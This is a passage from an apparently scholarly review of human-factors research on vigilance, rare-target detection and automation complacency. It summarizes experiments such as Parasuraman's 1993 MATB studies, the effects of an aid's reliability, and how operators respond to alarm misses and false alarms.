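Rarity moves the criterion less when signals are easier to distinguish from noise, because the formula divides ln(β) by d′. With equal costs and a signal probability of 1%, an ideal observer detects about 49% of signals if d′ is 3 and about 80% if d′ is 4. Making a failure more visible therefore helps the operator detect it, partly because its rarity then gives the operator less reason to doubt it.

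### How real observers compare with the ideal

Laboratory observers generally shift their criterion in the direction that would minimize errors, but when signals are very rare or very common, they don't shift it far enough. Human-factors researchers call this "sluggish beta". Observers facing rare signals therefore tend to detect more of them, and raise more false alarms, than an error-minimizing observer would.

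Craig found that the number of signals people report gradually comes to match the number that occur. This may be one reason their detection rates differ from those of an ideal observer, which makes the fewest possible errors. With a d′ of 2 and a signal probability of 2%, an observer would have to make 20 reports per 1,000 events to match the number of signals. About 8 of these would be correct and 12 would be false alarms, a detection rate of 40%. The ideal observer would make only about 5 reports and detect 17% of the signals.

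Jane Mackworth's sweep-clock results, published in 1965, allow a rough comparison with real data. Signals occupied about 1.25% of the time slices for the group with the blank clock face and 0.85% for the group with two marks. The last column shows what an ideal observer with the same sensitivity would detect if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

| Clock face | Minutes of watch | Detected | Ideal observer |
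|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0–10 | 72% | 69% |
| Blank | 50–60 | 59% | 58% |
| Two marks | 0–10 | 76% | 64% |
| Two marks | 50–60 | 58% | 37% |

The first group came close to the ideal throughout. The second detected many more signals than the ideal observer would have, but also made more false alarms. These figures are group averages and depend on Mackworth's choice of time slice, so small differences mean little. The second group's 21-point gap at the end of the watch is harder to dismiss.

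Such a gap does not prove that people judged badly, because the calculation depends on how bad each type of error is, and participants may have weighed the errors differently. Someone who considered a miss about four times as bad as a false alarm would have behaved much like the second group. Researchers can test how close people come to the ideal only if they set how much each error counts, for example by paying or fining participants for each type of response.

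Some calculations also exaggerate how cautious people are, because the usual corrections for a zero false-alarm rate affect β as well as d′. Loeb and Binford calculated β both from ten-minute blocks and from whole sessions, in which far fewer scores were zero. The whole-session values were generally lower. Loeb and Binford suggested that the very high values often found in vigilance experiments may partly result from the method used to replace zeros.

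The ideal-observer calculation also leaves out the effort of looking. Jerison and his colleagues treated attention as a choice in which detecting a signal is rewarding and inspecting a non-signal is wasted effort. When signals are a small share of events, careful looking is rewarded less often, so people inspect the display less carefully or stop inspecting it for a time.

Jerison's group described three states: alert observation, "blurred" observation in which people see less well, and distraction in which they report nothing. They showed that mixing these states can make β appear to rise sharply while d′ hardly changes. Loeb and Binford doubted that this was the full explanation. In their listening task, β rose while d′ showed no general decline, and in other experiments people gave less confident ratings late in a session, as they would if their criterion had really changed. Loeb and Binford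 also found that the signal rate mattered more for sounds than for lights. If looking away explained the effect of rare signals, the rate should have mattered more for lights, because people cannot look away from a sound.

### Rare targets in visual search

Researchers have found a similar effect in visual search. In a vigilance task, each event is usually brief, and the observer waits for the next. In visual search, a person examines a picture for as long as necessary and decides whether it contains a target, as airport screeners do with X-ray images of bags. A target's prevalence is the share of pictures that contain it.

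Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported the low-prevalence effect in 2005. Their participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided faster that a display contained none, so they may have stopped searching too soon.

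Wolfe and colleagues repeated the finding in 2007 with simulated X-ray images of luggage. They attributed the extra misses to a change in criterion, with no loss of sensitivity, which agrees with Baddeley and Colquhoun's result. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better criterion failed, but inserting short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer worked. People kept the more lenient criterion when targets became rare again, much as in the experiments on expectations carried over from training.

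Hurrying through the pictures does not seem to be the only reason people miss rare targets. If it were, people should also hurry when targets are very common. In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert put a target in 98% of the images. False alarms increased, but people did not answer "target present" any faster, and they took much longer to say that a target was absent. In a second experiment, the prevalence rose and fell over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people spent before answering "absent" followed the prevalence, but sensitivity did not.

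These results suggest that people change their behavior in two separate ways when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before they report an object, and they stop searching earlier. Stopping early can cause a miss even when the target would have been obvious, because the person never looks at it.

Some of the misses in the original experiments may have been accidental key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that people who press the "absent" key hundreds of times sometimes press it again before they can stop themselves. When they repeated the search with rare targets but let participants correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also allowed corrections, but in a harder search through simulated luggage, and participants still missed many rare targets. Accidental key presses therefore explain more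 of the effect in easy searches than in difficult ones.

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues asked 14 observers to interpret chest X-rays and found that varying the prevalence of abnormalities between 2% and 28% had no significant effect on accuracy. They calculated accuracy from confidence ratings, using a measure that does not depend on the observer's criterion. Their result is therefore consistent with a change in criterion. The observers could tell abnormal images from normal ones equally well, but they might not have reported the same share of abnormalities if asked for a simple yes or no.

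The effect also appears among radiologists at work. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal breast-screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. Part of this difference may come from the consequences of a report and not from prevalence alone, since only reports in the clinic led to further tests for patients.

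## Monitoring automation while doing other tasks

People who supervise automation often cannot give it their full attention because they have other work to do. An airline pilot, for example, watches the autopilot while talking to controllers and managing fuel. Researchers have tested whether automation complacency occurs and how much of it this other work explains.

### Steering by hand or watching an autopilot

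In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) compared people who steered a simple system with people who watched it being steered. Eighteen people took part, and those who steered noticed changes in the system faster and more accurately. An earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, details what appears to be the same experiment.

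A target moved around a screen while a random disturbance kept pushing a cursor away from it. Some participants used a joystick to bring the cursor back. For the others, a simulated autopilot did this, with a short delay and small errors. The stick normally controlled mainly the cursor's speed, but occasionally the computer switched it to control mainly acceleration, which made the cursor harder to keep steady. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed this change. If they had not responded after six seconds, the computer gradually restored the normal settings.

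Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained four to six changes, whether the person steered or watched. Changes were equally common in both conditions, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

Kessel and Wickens had identified in advance why each role might help. People who steer learn more exactly how the system normally responds, can test it by moving the stick, and can feel a change through the hand as well as see it. But they also correct for the change without thinking, which makes it less visible on the screen, and they have less attention to spare. In this task the advantages of steering outweighed the disadvantages, and were about five times as large as in an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which each person did both jobs. Kessel and Wickens thought people who switched between the jobs had relied too much on what they saw, even when they could also feel the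 change.

People who steered for three days and then watched for three days were better at watching than people who had watched from the start, but three days of watching gave people only a small advantage when they began to steer, and it disappeared after a day.

Pilots produced the opposite result in a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, which *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. On some landings they steered in one direction, such as left and right, while the autopilot handled the other. They took longer to notice failures in the direction they were steering, and they missed some of these failures but none in the direction the autopilot controlled.

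William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right because steering helps people detect a failure only if it gives them direct evidence of the failure and leaves them enough attention to use it. Otherwise it just adds work. Following a target on a screen probably meets these conditions better than landing in gusty wind. Gawron considers this explanation plausible, although none of the experiments she reviews varied the two conditions separately.

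In *The Internal Model*, participants also did a second task on some trials, using a finger of the left hand to keep an unstable cursor centered. The second task reduced failure detection in both roles, especially for people who were steering. Making it harder had little further effect. In 1980, Wickens and Kessel compared two kinds of second task. According to Gawron, people watching the autopilot got worse at noticing failures when they also did mental arithmetic, but not when they did a second steering task. For people who were steering, it was the second steering task that made them worse. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watching uses the same mental resources as arithmetic, so automation "merely shifts the locus of processing demands" and may not reduce the operator's workload.

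### A radar aid that failed twice

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people who rely on a machine to stop looking for what it misses, but they did not find this in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*.

The participants were 40 paid students with no experience of air traffic control. Each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a label beside each one gave its altitude. The students had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of them had a computer aid that displayed an alert when it detected such a pair. The experimenters told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs, and that catching those was an important part of their task.

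The aid announced 22 of the 24 pairs, a reliability of about 92%. It missed one pair about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. The students without an aid saw the same pairs.

| | Students with the aid | Students without an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early pair detected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Late pair detected | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
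| Average time to detect early pair | 28 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Average time to detect late pair | 26 seconds | 24 seconds |

The two groups had almost identical detection rates. The only reliable difference was that students with the aid took twice as long to notice the first failure as students without it. This gap later nearly disappeared, mainly because the students without the aid became slower. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that it would grow as students came to depend on the aid.

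Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students took their role as a backup seriously enough to keep looking. Both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness, and both became more tired and bored over the two hours. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues put more weight on the students having no other task to do while watching the radar screen.

The students' one additional duty was to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. To find the Xs, they had to look at the same labels that would reveal a pair the aid had missed, so the extra duty kept their eyes on the automated task. A pilot who turns to a fuel panel, by contrast, has to look away from the autopilot's instruments.

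The long time limit also raised detection rates. Both groups took more than ten seconds on average to detect even the early pair, so many of these detections would have counted as misses under a ten-second limit.

### The tasks in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery

To study people with competing tasks, Parasuraman's group used the MATB, which Comstock and Arnegard had developed at NASA's Langley Research Center. According to NASA's record of their 1992 report, *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, the tasks resemble what aircrew do in flight, the experimenter controls them closely, and participants need not be pilots. The battery is still in use, and Vogl and colleagues (2024) describe a US Army version with the same four main tasks of monitoring, tracking, communications and fuel management.

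Parasuraman's group left out communications and presented the other three tasks in separate windows on one screen. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes the tasks. In the tracking task, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the center of its window. In the fuel task, the participant kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps from several supply tanks. The pumps worked at different speeds, and occasionally one stopped for a minute.

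In the monitoring task, participants watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. The pointers wavered constantly, normally around the middle of the scale. In a malfunction, a pointer began to waver around a higher or lower point. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, four on each gauge, at unpredictable times.

An automatic system handled most of the malfunctions by turning on a red warning light and correcting the gauge within four seconds. When the automation failed, the red light stayed off and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After a correct response, the pointer returned to the middle and held still for a moment. If the participant did not respond correctly in that time, the computer corrected the fault and recorded a miss.

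This made the failures hard to notice. The lights suggested that nothing was wrong, and a missed failure corrected itself without any message, so participants had little chance to learn how many they were missing. Real equipment can fail with just as little warning. In a 1968 simulator experiment that Gawron reviews, Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot simply stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. Pilots missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

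### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman's group expected people to soon stop questioning automation that always worked equally well, and so to monitor it badly, but to stay alert if its performance varied. They based this prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, especially if later encounters are all alike.

Their main experiment therefore compared constant with variable reliability. The Navy report describes 24 adults aged 19 to 43, in groups that differed only in how often the automation failed:

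| Condition | Automation reliability | Failures left to the participant in each 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable | Switched between 87.5% and 56.25% every 10 minutes | 2 or 7, alternating |
| Final 20 minutes, everyone | 0% | 16 |

Half of the participants used automation with constant reliability, split equally between the high and low levels, and half used automation with variable reliability. Both halves had to catch an average of 4.5 failures per block while the automation was running, so a difference between them could not come from failures being rarer for one half.

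Participants first practiced all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told participants that the gauges would be automatic, so they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. The experimenters also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable, and that they had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed.

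Each person then did four sessions of three ten-minute blocks. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched off the automation to simulate a complete breakdown, so participants had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

The variable-reliability group was soon detecting more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes but was significant in every later block. In a full article on the research, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) place the divergence somewhat later, after about 20 minutes with the automation.

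People usually quote detection rates of 33% for constant reliability and 82% for variable reliability, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. In one block, up to half of the constant-reliability group detected no failures.

The scores of zero do not prove that half of the participants had stopped looking at the gauges, because a participant had only two failures to catch in a block with 87.5% reliable automation. If the chance of catching each failure was one in three, about 45% of participants would miss both. With seven failures in a block, only about 6% would miss all of them.

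When the automation shut down, the constant-reliability group detected more of the malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable-reliability group. The two groups had done equally well by hand at the start, but up to 100 minutes of steady automation had left the constant-reliability group less ready to take over.

Parasuraman and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations of the difference between the groups. The people who detected more failures did not respond more slowly, and their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse, so they had not done better on the gauges by neglecting the other tasks.

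The absolute level of reliability made no significant difference either. People who had to catch seven failures in a block did no better than people who had to catch two, although vigilance research would predict better detection when signals are more common. But each level had only six people, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Later experiments varied reliability over a wider range.

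The Navy report lists 24 participants, but the article's abstract lists 40, most likely because the article covers two experiments and the report only one. That would leave 16 people for the other experiment. The 2010 review gives the low reliability level as 52%, while the Navy report gives 56.25%. If each block contained 16 malfunctions, 52% cannot be right, because automation that corrected eight of them would be 50% reliable and automation that corrected nine would be 56.25% reliable.

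### How many malfunctions the person and the computer caught together

A person who detects only 33% of automation failures may still do no worse with automation than without it, because the computer corrects most malfunctions and leaves only the rest to the person. Parasuraman's group therefore also measured the total share of malfunctions that the person and the computer corrected.

A rough version of this calculation needs a manual detection rate. Gawron cites a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman, Molloy, Mouloua and Hilburn, in which people who did tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring by hand detected 70% of the malfunctions. People with automated gauges detected less than 40% of the failures left to them. The table uses 70% for manual work and applies the 33% rate to both levels of constant reliability.

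| Condition | Corrected by the automation | Share of the rest that the person detects | Corrected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 33% | about 71% |
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 33% | about 92% |
| Variable reliability | 72% on average | 82% | about 95% |

Even with poor monitoring, automation that was 87.5% reliable left far fewer malfunctions uncorrected than manual work did, but at 56.25% reliability, poor monitoring eliminated this advantage.

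The risk is greatest when the automation stops completely, because the person is then the only safeguard. In the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% reliable or better, though their own experiments did not test automation that reliable.

### The effect of workload

In the second 1993 experiment, participants only monitored the gauges. They detected close to 100% of failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

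The shifted pointers were therefore easy enough to notice within ten seconds. The result also explains why Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had only a radar screen to watch, performed so well with an unreliable aid.

The manual condition helps separate the effect of workload from the effect of automation. When people did all the work by hand, adding the tracking and fuel tasks lowered detection from nearly 100% to about 70%. Giving the gauges to constant-reliability automation lowered it further, to 33%.

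Some of the second drop in detections may come from the instructions or the rarity of malfunctions rather than from too much trust in the automation. During manual practice, the experimenters asked people to give equal attention to all three tasks, but when the automation started they told people to concentrate on the other two. The automated blocks also left people far fewer malfunctions to catch. Thackray and Touchstone, by contrast, had told students that backing up the aid was an important part of their task.

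The misses were avoidable even under high workload. With the same three tasks and instructions, the variable-reliability group detected 82% of the failures without doing noticeably worse on tracking or fuel. The constant-reliability group could probably have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse on the other tasks. Workload seems to make people choose what to watch, and their experience of the automation affects that choice.

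Another experiment in the Navy report tested the effect of reducing workload. Twenty-four young adults did the three MATB tasks by hand, and the experimenters repeatedly automated one task for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. People monitoring the gauges by hand responded significantly faster while the computer handled one of the other tasks. Their accuracy also improved, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice, perhaps because the tasks became easier.

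The experimenters also tested how closely these people watched whichever task the computer had taken over. The automation occasionally worked imperfectly, for instance by letting the tracking target drift or responding late to a gauge. Participants reported having noticed 50% of these lapses in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These rates depend on memory as well as attention, since people reported the lapses only at the end of some blocks. They are still low for people who had two other tasks instead of three.

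*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports an experiment in which automation also freed attention for other tasks. When the computer took over target finding, the 11 qualified pilots tracked more accurately and responded faster to the gauges. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation lists workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

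In the second 1993 experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all the failures. This result does not count against underload theories, because the participants still had two to seven failures to catch every ten minutes and the sessions lasted half an hour.

### Moving the gauges into view

Extra tasks may make people miss more automation failures simply because people cannot look at two places at once. In the early MATB experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the tracking and fuel tasks. Participants who watched the tracking window might have seen the pointers too poorly to notice a fault. If so, designers could solve much of the problem by moving the automated display.

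Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by putting the gauges in the center of the screen. Twelve nonpilots did tracking and fuel management by hand while the automation monitored the gauges. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. As before, each person did four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

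As before, people monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. There was no trade-off between gauge monitoring and the other tasks, or between speed and accuracy. Singh and colleagues concluded that placing the gauges centrally does not prevent poor monitoring.

An experiment with six people in each group is too small to support such a firm conclusion. It shows that poor monitoring can persist with central gauges, but it could not show whether the new position helped a little. The central gauges were also in a different part of the screen from the tracking symbol, so people still had to look away from one to read the other.

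In 1997, Duley and colleagues removed this remaining distance by laying the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone following the symbol was already looking toward the pointers. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people still detected automation failures poorly. Looking toward the gauges was evidently not enough, because people can look at a display without attending to it. Laying moving pointers over a moving symbol also makes both harder to read. Researchers later recorded eye movements to measure how often people looked at the automated gauges and whether that was often enough.

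## How the automation's reliability changes detection

Moving the gauges did little to improve detection, but changing how reliably the automation worked made a large difference. The level of reliability can stay constant or change over time. Operators also have expectations about reliability, which may come from what they have been told rather than what they have seen. Researchers find these influences hard to separate, mainly because more reliable automation also leaves fewer failures to catch.

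### The level of reliability

Detection was similar at the two levels of constant reliability, so Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the signal rate had not affected their results. If they were right, people don't watch more closely when the automation fails three and a half times as often.

Groups of six are too small to support that conclusion. With groups that size, a test has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference between the groups is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

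Later studies did find that the level of reliability affected detection. In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable. But at every level tested, they detected failures less well than people who monitored the gauges themselves. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson reused the design of the original 1993 study, which had found no significant effect of level, and found that detection was significantly poorer when the automation was more reliable.

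### Why reliability and rarity change together

These results do not show that people trust reliable automation too much, because the groups also differed in how many failures they had to catch:

failures per hour = malfunctions per hour × (1 − reliability)

The gauge task produces 96 malfunctions an hour. Automation that is 56.25% reliable leaves 42 for the person to catch, and automation that is 87.5% reliable leaves 12. At 99% reliability, the person would have to catch about one an hour, and at 99.9%, about one every ten hours.

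Rarity alone would lower detection somewhat, since an observer who expects few signals has reason to demand more evidence before reporting one. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Treat each of the four gauges in each ten-second interval as one event, which makes 240 events in ten minutes, and suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad. An observer who makes as few errors as possible would then detect the following shares of the malfunctions:

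| Malfunctions left to the person in 10 minutes | Corresponding reliability | Detected if d′ is 3 | Detected if d′ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% (all by hand) | 73% | 91% |
| 7 | 56.25% | 63% | 87% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 46% | 79% |

This observer misses more malfunctions as the automation improves, even though the calculation assumes that the observer neither trusts the automation nor neglects the gauges. If d′ is 3, detection falls by 27 percentage points, which is most of the 37-point gap between detection by hand (70%) and detection with constant-reliability automation (33%). If d′ is 4, detection falls by only 12 points. The 12-point estimate is probably closer to the truth, because people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly every failure.

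One way to reduce the confusion is to keep the number of failures the same and change the number of malfunctions. For example, two failures in ten minutes could come from 16 malfunctions with 87.5% reliable automation, or from four with 50% reliable automation. But the person would see the automation succeed 14 times in the first condition and twice in the second, so this design does not isolate reliability completely.

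A better comparison for testing complacency is a group that monitors the gauges by hand but has only two malfunctions to find every ten minutes. Rarity would be the main cause of the missed malfunctions if that group also missed most of them, whereas the automation would be if the group caught 70%. The results of May and colleagues give some evidence that the automation matters, because people did worse with it than by hand even when it was least reliable, which is when the two conditions differ least in how rare malfunctions are.

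Experimenters can also switch off the automation for everyone at the end, as Parasuraman's group did. All participants then face the same number of malfunctions, so any difference between them must come from their earlier experience.

Another experiment varied the frequency of failures and the level of automation separately. Pilots diagnosed failures more accurately when the failure frequency was 75% than when it was 25%, while the level of automation made no significant difference. Even 25% is far higher than the failure rate pilots encounter in service.

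### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman's group explained the advantage of variable reliability with Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view early and stick to it. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encourage this. On this account, people whose automation had constant reliability decided early that it worked well enough and did not reconsider.

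If people's beliefs about a system with steady reliability were fixed, they should use it in much the same way throughout an experiment. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation, describes two 2022 experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues that tested something close to this. Participants classified underwater vessels and could accept or ignore an automated aid's suggestion. The aid was always 75% reliable for some participants, while its reliability switched between 55% and 95% for others.

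People with the steady aid accepted its suggestions more and more often. People whose aid began at 55% reliable slowly increased their use when it improved, while people whose aid began at 95% cut their use more sharply when it got worse. In 2023, Hutchinson and colleagues found that people given a 60% or 90% reliable aid tended to use it too little at first and were slow to adjust.

People therefore seem to keep learning, but slowly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* compares mathematical models of this learning, using data from 240 people who did the same kind of vessel classification. The best model was a version of the delta rule, in which a person revises an estimate of reliability after each outcome:

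new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the best-fitting version, the learning rate depends on how changeable the automation seems. If someone believes an aid is 87.5% reliable and then sees it fail, a learning rate of 0.02 lowers the estimate to about 86%, while a rate of 0.2 lowers it to 70%. A person who has seen the automation's performance change would have a learning rate closer to 0.2, and so would have reason to check the gauges again. This could produce the 1993 results without any fixed belief, although people in the data differed considerably in how they learned.

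Participants can also learn only from the failures they notice. In the gauge task, for example, the automation might handle nine of 16 malfunctions while a participant notices a third of the other seven. If the participant sees the red light for every corrected malfunction, the automation appears to have handled nine of about 11 malfunctions, so it seems about 79% reliable when it is actually 56% reliable. To a participant who notices 82% of the failures, it would seem 61% reliable. Poor monitoring can therefore persist, because people who rarely check the gauges see few of the failures that would show them they need to check more often.

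Langer's account may still hold for people with several tasks to do. The participants' only task was to classify vessels, and the researchers who fitted the learning models point out that operators under heavy workload might stop tracking the automation's performance and fall back on their earlier judgment. In the MATB, this pause in learning would look much like a fixed belief. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure people's estimates of reliability repeatedly during other tasks.

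### What operators expect

In most of these experiments, people's expectations came from their experience with the automation. Vanessa Bowden and colleagues separated the two in a simulated air traffic control experiment, *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2021). The automation found and resolved conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other, and it missed only one. Instructions led participants to expect either constant or variable reliability, and the failure came when they expected reliability to be either high or low.

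People detected the failure better when it came at a time when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability. The automation had behaved the same for everyone until then, so neither its record nor the rarity of its failures can explain the difference. The instructions may have worked simply by telling people when to look. That would still be useful in real work, where operators often know, for example, that an automatic system works poorly in heavy rain.

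Parasuraman and colleagues, by contrast, gave every participant the same instructions, so the variable-reliability group's advantage must have come from what its members saw the automation do. In a second 2004 paper, Bagheri and Jamieson found that complacency was more likely when people received no explanation of why an aid behaved as it did, which suggests that what people are told and what they see can together shape their expectations.

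### When an unreliable aid stops helping

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which people do better without an automated aid. They collected 35 results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses a situation and reports its diagnosis to the operator, and compared performance with and without the aid. For such aids, reliability usually means the share of all judgments that are correct, including those that nothing is wrong.

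Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the results and found that aids helped on average when they were more than about 70% reliable. People with less reliable aids did worse than people with none. When an aid was poor, people tended to protect their other tasks, so performance suffered mostly on the task that the aid was meant to help with.

The 70% figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true crossover could easily lie anywhere between about 55% and 85%. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41% of the variation between results, so the rest came from other differences between the studies.

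There is also a reason to expect the crossover to differ between tasks. Let m be the share of malfunctions that a person detects by hand, h the share of the automation's failures that the person detects, and r the automation's reliability. If only missed malfunctions count, the person and the automation together do as well as the person alone when

r + (1 − r) × h = m, which gives r = (m − h) / (1 − h)

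| Detection by hand (m) | Detection of the automation's failures (h) | Break-even reliability (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 33% | 55% |
| 70% | 60% | 25% |
| 95% | 33% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 88% |

The second row uses the figures from the 1993 gauge task. When people do a task well by hand, even a 90% reliable aid can make performance worse if they stop checking it. In a hard task, or under a heavy workload, a poor aid may still help because people would miss so much without it.

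In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids made people better at telling signals from non-signals, but the 60% aid did not. In recent studies of this kind, though, participants have performed well below the best possible with an aid's advice.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people were more accurate with a high-reliability aid than without one, but only when the decision was difficult. People with a low-reliability aid were slightly less accurate than people without one, though the difference may have been due to chance. An unreliable aid does not have to cause harm when people are free to ignore it, though that probably depends on whether they have time to judge for themselves.

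### Missed events and false alarms by the automation

Two aids with the same reliability can affect monitoring differently, depending on whether their errors are misses or false alarms. In 2001, the psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed that people respond to these errors in separate ways. He called acting on an alarm compliance, and refraining from action when there is no alarm reliance. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that alarms are often false. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn that something can be wrong even when there is no alarm, and they go back to watching the raw data.

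Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people do a simulated flight task while monitoring system gauges for failures. One group's alarm caught ten failures and missed five, while another group's caught ten and gave five false alarms. Dixon and Wickens counted both alarms as 67% reliable. People whose alarm missed failures did worse on the other flying tasks, presumably because they had to keep checking the gauges. People whose alarm gave false alarms did worse at monitoring the gauges.

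In 2007, Dixon and colleagues compared misses with false alarms, using alarms that were 60% reliable. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People who had the false alarms also did worse on a tracking task than people with no automation. Yet that same year, Wickens and Colcombe found in two experiments with student pilots that an alert for air traffic conflicts worked better when most of its errors were false alarms than when it had equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Air traffic may differ from monitoring gauges because a missed conflict is so serious, but the studies also used different numbers of errors, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

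An automated system's misses are harder for people to notice than its false alarms. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants failed to detect misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms, and they caught fewer failures of either kind when their workload was high. Unlike a miss, a false alarm draws attention to the display that is wrong, and a person who then checks it discovers the mistake.

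The same difference may explain why false alarms reduced trust more than misses did in *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, since people can hardly lose trust in an aid over an error they didn't notice.

In an experiment with automatic explosives detection for airport cabin baggage, screeners ignored many alarms when passengers' electronics stayed inside the bags, and so missed many bombs that the system had detected. They also missed most of the explosives that the system failed to flag, because they took the lack of an alarm to mean the bag was safe.

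#### How often people check

Schuler combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis of how people respond to alarms of different quality. People more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were true (a higher positive predictive value). They also more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more likely to mean that all was well (a higher negative predictive value).

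They also looked at the underlying information less often as either value rose. The slope was steeper for silence (−0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), which suggests that people respond more strongly to the risk of a miss, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey also found that small changes in the negative predictive value produced large changes in behavior.

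This sensitivity does not protect people when real events are rare. Schuler gives the example of an alarm that catches 80% of real events and correctly stays silent for 60% of the others. If 40 of every 100 events are real, silence is right 82% of the time. Suppose that the same alarm is used where only 2% of events are real:

| | 40% of events are real | 2% of events are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real events that the alarm catches | 80% | 80% |
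| Alarms that are true | 57% | 4% |
| Silences that are correct | 82% | 99.3% |

The alarm still misses one real event in five. But an operator who learns from experience will find that the alarm's silence is almost always correct, and will have little reason to check. Events are usually far more common in laboratory experiments than in real work, so the experiments may overstate how readily people discover that an aid misses events.

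Access to the underlying information also changes how people treat alarms. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), people who could not check an alarm that was often false frequently stopped responding to it. When they could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. Under a heavier workload, they began to ignore alarms again.

### How much of the task the automation does

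Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task a system takes over from the operator. The stages of a task are gathering information, analyzing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. The degree is higher when the system takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. An air traffic control aid that highlights two aircraft on converging paths has a lower degree of automation than an aid that orders one of them to climb.

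Linda Onnasch and colleagues compared degrees of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. The largest loss appeared when automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

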